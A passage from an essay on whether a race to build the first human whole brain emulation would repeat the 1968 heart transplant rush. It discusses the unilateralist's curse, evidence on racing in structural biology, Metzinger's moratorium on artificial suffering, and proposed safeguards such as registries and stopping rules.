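A harmful experiment can go ahead even if nobody is competing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine several people who all want what is best for everyone. Each decides separately whether to do something that would affect them all, and each estimate of its value contains a random error. If the plan is in fact harmful, and each of N people has a probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

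1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If each of 40 teams has a 5 percent chance of making this mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 percent. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. If a plan's harm is as large as the typical error in people's estimates of its value, there is about an even chance that at least one person in a group of only four will go ahead with it.

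The groups able to run an emulation would probably also be more optimistic than average, because people who think it is a bad idea are unlikely to spend years learning how to do it. Bostrom and colleagues mention this problem when they discuss letting everyone who could carry out a plan vote on it, since such a vote leaves out people who never acquired the ability because they disapproved.

The formula assumes that people make their mistakes independently, but the heart surgeons did not. If 40 teams had each had an independent 5 percent chance of going ahead, two would have operated on average, and the chance of ten or more doing so would have been about 1 in 50,000. In fact more than forty teams operated, after they had all learned at the same time that Barnard had gone first.

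The curse can therefore explain why somebody operates first, but not why dozens follow. When teams rely on the same evidence, a mistaken first attempt becomes less likely. If all 40 reached the same conclusion, the chance that anyone wrongly went ahead would be 5 percent instead of 87, but if one team did, they all would. Emulation groups could easily be in this position, because they use the same few wiring maps and many of the same methods. A convincing video of the first human emulation might change all their minds at once.

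Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in such a situation should share what they know, demand stronger evidence before acting, or leave the decision to the group. Their example is a large group of American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They kept to the pause until attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

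One objection to restraint is that mavericks have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that past experience does not clearly favor restraint, but they reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses their concession against them. The heart transplants fit both views, since the first few are far easier to defend than those of late 1968.

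### What competition did to research on proteins

Scientists cut corners when they race. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) examines structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database. The database scores each structure on how well it fits the experimental data, so Hill and Stein could measure quality without relying on anyone's opinion.

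They first estimated how many citations each structure would attract, using only what a researcher could have known before starting, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Then they compared promising structures, at the 90th percentile of predicted citations, with unpromising ones at the 10th. Teams were about 60 percent more likely to race each other to solve the promising structures. Researchers finished these about two and a half months sooner, but the quality of the structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

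Structures of promising proteins might be lower in quality because those proteins are harder to work with. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at structural-genomics groups, which try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. These groups have much less reason to worry about being first. Their quality also fell as proteins became more promising, but less than half as steeply as in other groups. After subtracting this smaller decline, Hill and Stein estimated that competition made researchers finish promising structures over four months sooner and lowered the structures' quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

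They also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. Some imagined that a rival team was almost certainly working on a very similar project, and others that this was very unlikely. Those with a likely rival planned to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4 percent lower on an index of six precautions. In a wider survey of 8,237 researchers in ten fields, competition shortened the planned time in every field.

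The small drop in planned checks is weaker evidence than the scores in the database, because people may not like to admit they would skip an experiment. Together, the two studies suggest that competition saves a lot of time but lowers quality somewhat. Neither study involved anything like an emulation that might suffer, and the risk of suffering could make researchers more careful.

Hill and Stein expect similar effects where researchers agree on which projects are important, lose a lot by finishing second, and produce better work when they take more time. Most people in the field would probably agree that the first human emulation is important, and longer testing on animals should improve it.

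It is less clear whether a group would lose much by coming second. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams that lost a race to publish a protein structure were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish at all. The winners received more attention, but the losers still received some. The second group to emulate a human would probably also become famous, so groups should have less reason to hurry than if only the first group would. They may still hurry if they overestimate what they would lose.

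Later teams can often repair rushed work, but doing so is expensive. To improve a protein structure, researchers usually have to grow a new crystal and repeat the whole experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that improving low-quality structures has cost between $1.5 and $8.8 billion since 1971.

The most detailed scanning methods destroy the brain, so if a group in a hurry used one and failed to record something important, nobody could go back and measure it. Faults in the software would be much easier to correct.

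### Reasons to expect fewer competitors

In 1968 a hospital could try one transplant with the staff and machines it already had, then stop. Zerbini changed his mind the day after Barnard's operation. A group that wanted to make the first human emulation would have to commit billions of dollars years ahead, so it could not react to news that quickly. Perhaps two or three groups would have the money, and in most versions of Armstrong and colleagues' model, fewer teams mean less danger.

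AI may also have removed much of the commercial reward for emulating a human first. Carl Shulman argued in 2010 that emulations could replace humans in almost any mental work. If emulation were the main way to automate such work, companies would have an enormous reason to be first. But AI systems already do a great deal of it, and by the time anyone can emulate a human, AI will probably do most of it more cheaply than emulations could.

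Other reasons to hurry would remain. Eon wants emulations to help humans keep up with AI, so faster progress in AI gives it more reason to rush. People who hope to survive as emulations might pay for scans of their own brains, however good AI becomes. Schons sees emulations mainly as a scientific tool that would let researchers run some experiments on a computer before trying them in living brains. This use is the least likely to cause a race, because an inaccurate emulation would be of little use to researchers.

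A race to emulate a human brain may also have no clear end point. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* predicts that researchers will emulate more and more aspects of the brain over a long period, with noisy and expensive partial results. It was clear when a surgeon had moved a human heart into another person's chest, but an emulation might hold a conversation without forming memories, or imitate a generic brain rather than a particular person's.

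Gradual progress would make it harder for any group to win outright but easier to claim victory, as Eon did with its fly. Several groups could each claim a first in human emulation by choosing a definition that suited them. These claims would resemble the national firsts of 1968, except that groups could keep inventing new kinds of firsts.

Researchers have not agreed on how competitive the field will be. Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) named this one of the two greatest uncertainties about emulation, along with the development of tiny probes that could record from living brains. They thought researchers would most likely achieve emulation and use it for moderately cooperative ends. Today's laboratories cooperate, which supports this view, but the brain maps they share are of flies and fish and have little commercial value. Laboratories might share less if a human emulation were within reach.

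### Copying a finished emulation

Cost is much less of a barrier to a rush once someone has succeeded. A team that wanted to repeat Barnard's operation needed its own surgeons, a suitable donor and months of intensive care. A group that obtained a finished scan and its software would need only computers, and could skip nearly everything that had made the first emulation expensive.

How many groups could do this depends again on which technology arrives last. If sufficiently powerful computers arrive last, only a few organizations could run the copied files at first. If scanning arrives last, Sandberg expects that a few brains might serve as templates for many emulations.

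The original group would have commercial reasons to keep its files secret, and ethical ones if it had promised to protect the subject, but it might fail. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* calls it implausible that a single project could reach a human emulation without leaks. The paper mainly discusses the risk that AI developers would use the partial results, but the same leaks could help anyone who wanted to run the emulation.

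Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, also thought the risk depends heavily on computer security. They expected open research and free software to make the technology safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure, but possibly more dangerous if anyone can easily break in and steal computing time. They tentatively favored openness. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, openness could lower or raise the risk, because it might reduce enmity but would also show each group how close its rivals were.

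Eckersley and Sandberg also concluded that emulation would be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. This is a reasonable argument about society, since slow computers limit how many copies anyone can run, but it doesn't cover the quality of the first emulations. A group that hurried to finish while computers were slow might have less time to test whether its emulation would suffer.

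If forty groups ran the same emulation file, any flaw in it would be in every copy. With forty heart teams, one failure did not mean that the next transplant would fail, because each had its own patient and donor. If the emulation was conscious, each copy could suffer from the flaw, and a single company could run more copies than there were heart recipients in 1968. The groups would learn little from running identical copies. To learn more, they would have to change them, and each changed copy could be a new experiment on someone who had never agreed to it.

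## Would failed emulations bring the work to a halt?

Heart surgeons stopped because their patients kept dying, and the deaths were public. A group whose emulation failed could pause it, change a setting and start again the same day. The group would have less reason to treat one failure as a defeat, and outsiders might never hear of it.

### How failure would show

In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (2025), Linssen and Koene, who both work at the Carboncopies foundation, describe several ways an emulation could go wrong. If the software that traces neurons misses some connections, the emulation could lose memories or remember things wrongly. A computer calculates the brain's activity in small time steps, and if the steps are too long, the model neurons fire in unison when real ones would not. Cheap emulations might also develop mental disorders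 that do not exist in nature.

Some faults would be obvious, but others would be very hard to notice. An emulation whose speech areas did not work could be in pain without being able to say so. Another might chat cheerfully after losing ten years of memories. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger warns that conscious machines might suffer in ways humans cannot imagine, and that we might be unable to find out. A human emulation should be easier to understand than a machine unlike any animal, but only to the extent that it accurately copies a human brain.

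Failed emulations would also be hard to count. In 1969 a registry could count heart transplants because each one used up a donor's heart, and most patients soon died on a known date. If an emulation's makers pause it, save it and never start it again, it has neither died nor survived. Anders Sandberg told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that emulations could have "partial deaths". One might be destroyed and restored from a backup, losing only the memories it had formed since.

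A group could also try one scan with many different settings and show only the best result. If each version had a 10 percent chance of seeming normal for a day, there would be about an 88 percent chance that at least one of twenty versions would (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). People who saw only that version would think the method worked.

When a heart recipient died, nobody disputed that a person had died. Linssen and Koene write that there is no agreement on the moral status of an emulation, or on which mental ability would give it one. A company could therefore call a disturbed emulation a software bug while its critics called it an injured person, and examining the emulation could not settle the dispute.

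### Recording a run and stopping it

Emulation has one great advantage over surgery, because its makers could record everything that happened in the model and stop it at once. In 1968 doctors could not examine a recipient's heart muscle without opening his chest, whereas an emulation's makers could examine any neuron. They might also have plenty of time to do so, if the emulation ran as slowly as the Fudan simulation.

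But the makers would also have to understand what they saw. Barnard had clear X-rays of Washkansky's lungs and still treated him for the wrong disease. Linssen and Koene concede that researchers cannot yet generally tell what a pattern of firing neurons means. The makers also could not compare the whole pattern with the original, since nobody can record every neuron in a living human brain.

A complete record would also be enormous. Recording whether each of 86 billion neurons fired in each millisecond would take about 11 terabytes per second of the emulation's life, before compression. Most groups would probably save the emulation's state now and then and rerun it from the last saved point to study a fault, which would repeat any suffering the emulation had gone through.

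Stopping at once also requires someone to be watching. With enough computing power, an emulation could run much faster than a brain. At a thousand times normal speed, one left alone for an eight-hour night would live through eleven months.

The makers might not be free to end a failed run for good. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes Sandberg's argument that if we may not pull the plug on a human patient, we may not do it to an emulation in the same condition. He feared that this could leave us with many emulation "patients" who needed a lot of computing power and had no realistic chance of a cure. Pausing them would be kinder than running them, because a paused emulation presumably feels nothing, and unlike deletion it would allow for a later repair. But somebody would have to keep the files safe until a repair was possible, which a bankrupt company could not do.

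Being able to record and stop a run would make a single failure less harmful, provided someone recognized it. It would also make the group more likely to continue, because it would have a list of errors to correct and could try again with the same scan. A surgeon whose patient died had an autopsy report but needed another patient to try again.

### What would replace the other brakes of 1969

Surgeons stopped mainly because patients died, but a shortage of donors, reluctant cardiologists and hospitals, costs and bad publicity also made it harder to continue or resume. Most of these would be only weak obstacles to emulation. A shortage of donors, for example, would not stop a group that already had a scan.

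Scientists who supply brain maps and models could act somewhat as the cardiologists did. They could withhold new data from a group they disapproved of, but they could not take back what they had already published. Companies that rent out computers could have a role like that of the hospitals. Few groups own enough processors to run a model the size of a human brain, so most would have to rent them. A computing company could require an outside review first, though it might not be able to tell an emulation from any other large program.

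Investors would probably do the most to slow the work at first. If a human emulation cost tens of billions of dollars and visibly failed, its backers might not pay for a second. Carboncopies already fears a "winter" of funding and trust if companies promise too much. It compares the publicity for Eon's fly to the 1989 press conference announcing cold fusion, which led only to a lasting stigma.

Investors, however, would react to disappointing results rather than to suffering. They might keep funding an unhappy emulation if it did useful work, and abandon a contented one that could not hold a conversation. They would also lose much of their influence once a scan was finished, because further runs would be cheap.

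Journalists would find it harder to check results than in 1968, when they could ask a hospital whether a patient was still alive. According to Carboncopies, the website Futurism described the fly's movements in Eon's video in detail without realizing that a pre-programmed body had produced them. If a human emulation went wrong in private, the public would probably learn of it only from someone who worked on it.

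A halt is therefore most likely after an expensive first attempt that obviously fails. It is much less likely if the first emulation seems to work and its faults appear only after other groups have copies. In that case, the protection of emulations would depend on rules made beforehand.

### Sandberg's rule

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposed judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. He thought it best to assume that an emulation could have "the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly (quoted in BioEdge). A laboratory would then need the same justification for hurting an emulated mouse as for hurting a real one.

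The rule's great advantage is that it does not require a theory of consciousness. Ethics committees could apply it now, using the standards they already have for animals and people. They would require a great deal for a human being but little for a fly, because laboratories need hardly any permission to experiment on flies.

Sandberg's rule works less well if there is no clear original. The first human model that Schons expects would combine data from many brains. The Fudan team based its simulation's rough wiring on a scan of one researcher, but hardly anyone would say the simulation deserved to be treated as him. The rule needs a threshold for how closely a model must resemble a brain before the rule applies.

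A faulty emulation may also have mental properties that the original never had. A bad copy of a healthy volunteer might be in constant pain. Sandberg told Live Science that flawed early scans might produce brain-damaged emulations, and that we would have a duty to take care of them. Such a duty would make failure expensive, which could persuade groups to test more carefully before a run, but could also tempt them to delete the evidence of a failure.

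Researchers might try giving an emulation a virtual painkiller by turning down the parts of the model that process pain. But people learn from pain what to avoid, and *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) expresses doubt that a machine could keep this function without the suffering. Short-term pain relief during a test seems easier to defend, since patients manage without pain during an operation. It would still change the brain that the researchers were trying to reproduce, though, and it would not relieve fear or confusion.

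### Metzinger's moratorium

Metzinger wants a worldwide ban until 2050 on all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argues that nobody should risk increasing suffering in the world without very good reasons. Conscious machines could increase it enormously and irreversibly, because there might one day be far more of them than people. Nobody can calculate this risk without a good theory of consciousness or suffering, and he considers it unethical to take such a large risk blindly. Meanwhile, he wants research on suffering, which could end the ban early or extend it.

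He also names four conditions that any system must meet before it can suffer:

- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so it experiences a pain as its own.
- It has states that it wants to end.
- It experiences these states as simply real, and cannot step back and recognize them as products of its own processing. Metzinger calls this transparency.

Engineers could prevent suffering by leaving out any one of the four conditions. For example, they might build a machine that was aware but had no sense of self. Metzinger does not claim that meeting all four is enough for suffering, but he thinks we should treat any system that meets them as if it can suffer.

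Builders of a human emulation could not avoid the problem this way, because humans meet all four conditions and a model that lacked one would no longer reproduce a human brain. Metzinger's argument is therefore stronger against emulation than against most other kinds of AI, at least if a computer can be conscious.

His date of 2050 fits emulation less well, because even by Schons's optimistic forecast, nobody will emulate a human before the late 2040s. A ban until 2050 would mainly stop work on flies, fish and mice, so researchers would reach that date without the animal experiments that could have shown them what goes wrong. Metzinger himself admits a similar problem, that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering may be what first creates it.

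People can also disagree with him that preventing suffering should take priority over increasing happiness. Someone who weighs the two equally would also count the people who hope to live on as emulations and the patients whom better brain models might help.

Others object to the reasoning behind the ban. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* criticizes it. In an open review of that paper, Jonathan Edwards of University College London agreed that Metzinger's case was muddled and mixed up categories, but thought the paper's own argument was too thin to publish. One can doubt the four conditions, which depend partly on Metzinger's own theory of the self, and still accept that the risk is unknown.

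Nobody has the power to impose a worldwide ban, and Metzinger does not expect much from governments. He served on the European Commission's expert group on AI from 2018 to 2020, and reports that it removed artificial suffering and two other long-term risks from its final documents, mainly because industry lobbyists saw them as a danger to their marketing. He concludes that scientists will have to find a solution themselves. Microbiologists managed a voluntary pause in 1974, but the cardiologists who asked for one in 1968 did not get it, and a single unwilling group could break a pause on emulation.

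In *Applied ethics*, Metzinger (2025) wrote that there was still no widely accepted theory of consciousness, nor agreement on methods or on what a theory should explain. He expected that consciousness researchers would increasingly have to take part in public debates. The lack of agreement supports his claim that nobody can calculate the risk, but it also suggests that a ban meant to last until science has an answer could last a very long time.

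### Testing an emulation against the original

Linssen and Koene assume that human emulation will work, and ask how anyone would know that an emulation was good enough. They propose two sets of tests. The first compares the network's activity with that of a real brain, for example how often and how regularly neurons fire, and how strongly different neurons fire together. The second uses ordinary psychological tests, including mazes, memory tasks and naming the color in which a word is printed. The emulation should also remember things that only the original person knew.

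A good test result matches the original person's, even if the score is low. If the person had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too. Linssen and Koene suggest testing immediately after the upload, because waking up in a computer would probably change anyone's personality and goals. They also want minimum legal standards for quality, and clear liability for companies whose emulations are defective from the start or deteriorate because the company runs them too cheaply.

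They admit that even a comprehensive set of tests would be "necessary, but not sufficient". Scientists do not agree on which tests to include or what score is good enough. An emulation that could neither see nor speak would fail every psychological test, but might still feel. Testing an emulation also requires running it, so if it suffers while running, the test contributes to the harm.

Researchers can avoid some of this risk by testing their methods before using them on anyone. Carboncopies, which presented its Brain Emulation Challenge at a neuroscience meeting in November 2025, creates artificial brains for the challenge whose wiring and behavior it knows completely. It gives other researchers the data a scan would produce, and they try to reconstruct the brain. Carboncopies can then show them exactly where they went wrong. But the artificial brains contain only what their designers thought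 to include, so a method could pass the challenge and still fail on a person if real brains depend on something nobody has discovered.

In its 2026 reply to Eon, Carboncopies also insisted that researchers look inside the model, both while the animal is doing something and while it is not. Otherwise a good body model can hide a bad brain model, as Eon's may have done. Similarly, if the makers of a human emulation added an ordinary language model to help it speak, it could sound sensible whatever was happening in the emulated brain.

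Current models are far from meeting such standards. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) compares twelve landmark simulations on ten biological features. It finds that they generally model connections well, but that researchers have done little to check them against behavior. Zanichelli and colleagues left ethics and consciousness out of their survey because it was a technical document. That is reasonable for one survey, but somebody has to address both subjects before a human emulation is possible.

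### Safeguards that the heart transplants suggest

The events of 1968 suggest four further safeguards: a registry, a small number of approved centers, success in animals first, and a rule for stopping. These are inferences from the transplant history, and each would be hard to enforce.

A registry should exist before the first human run. The American heart registry was not fully organized until after the busiest year of transplants. Groups would have to report each run before it began, with the scan and settings they planned to use, and later report how long it ran and why it ended. This would stop them from presenting the best of twenty versions as the only one. Journals and public funders could turn away groups that did not register. But a private company may not need either, and could describe its unregistered runs as software tests.

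Governments could limit human emulation to a few approved centers, as Medicare later did for heart transplants by paying only the centers it chose. They would need a law, because no insurance program will be paying for the first emulations. The limit would have little effect if someone copied an emulation's files and ran them in a country without such a law.

Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, argues that protecting emulations depends more on well-designed institutions than on individual ethics, and that several competing institutions would probably protect them better than one central body. A single licensing authority could make a mistake that nobody else was able to correct, or become too friendly with the companies it approved. But if a group needed permission from only one of several competing bodies, it would choose the most lenient. Competing bodies would protect emulations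 better if any one of them could block a run.

Most plans already put animals before humans, for practical reasons. To serve as a safeguard, this order would need a definition of success. Researchers could teach a mouse the way through a maze, scan its brain, and see whether the emulation knew the way. They could repeat the test with the emulation's connections shuffled, to check that the wiring was responsible. Funders and ethics committees could require this result in several mice before they considered a human.

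Even then, a human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain, and a mouse cannot tell us if it feels strange. The animal experiments would also have victims if Sandberg is right that we should treat an emulated mouse like a real one.

### What a stopping rule could have done in Montreal

A group could also decide in advance which results would make it stop. The Montreal Heart Institute shows why such a rule would have to cover many groups together. None of its nine heart recipients lived for six months. If each patient has a probability p of living that long, the chance that all n patients die earlier is

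(1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose a team rules out any value of p that would make its results less than 5 percent likely. The highest survival rate it cannot rule out is then

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For Montreal's nine patients this is 1 − 0.05^(1/9), or about 28 percent. The table gives the result for other numbers of patients:

| Patients, none alive after six months | Highest survival rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
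| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 9 | 28% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

A surgeon whose only patient had died could still believe that almost all future patients would survive. After nine deaths, the surgeons in Montreal could still believe that more than a quarter of their future patients would live for six months, and many dying people would have thought that chance worth taking.

Suppose every hospital had promised to stop if its first five patients all died within six months. If the true survival rate was 18 percent, as in Friedberg's count, only 37 percent of hospitals that reached five patients would have had to stop (0.82⁵ ≈ 0.37). Most hospitals never did five transplants, so the rule would not have affected them. A rule based on all hospitals' combined results would have worked much sooner, but it would have needed a registry and someone with the authority to stop every team.

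Such a rule must also limit how many patients a team treats while it waits for results. The Montreal team did its ninth transplant on 29 November 1968, just before its first patient would have reached six months after surgery if he had lived.

Emulation groups would face the same problem with even smaller numbers. The first few groups might have only one or two subjects each, too few for any rule of this kind to stop them. Running the same scan nine times would not produce nine independent cases, because every run would share the scan's flaws.

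An emulation's makers would do better to pause it after a single warning sign agreed on beforehand, such as a request from the emulation to stop, the loss of an ability it had the day before, or brain activity that accompanies severe pain in patients. They could tolerate many false alarms because they could pause the emulation while they looked for the cause, which a surgeon could not do with a patient. Someone outside the team should control the pause, because a team that has spent billions and fears a rival will be tempted to explain the warning away. Even an independent observer could miss an emulation that was suffering but showed none of the agreed signs.

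The formula also applies to good results. If nine emulations of different people showed no sign of suffering, the true rate of suffering could still be as high as 28 percent, even if the tests never missed a case.
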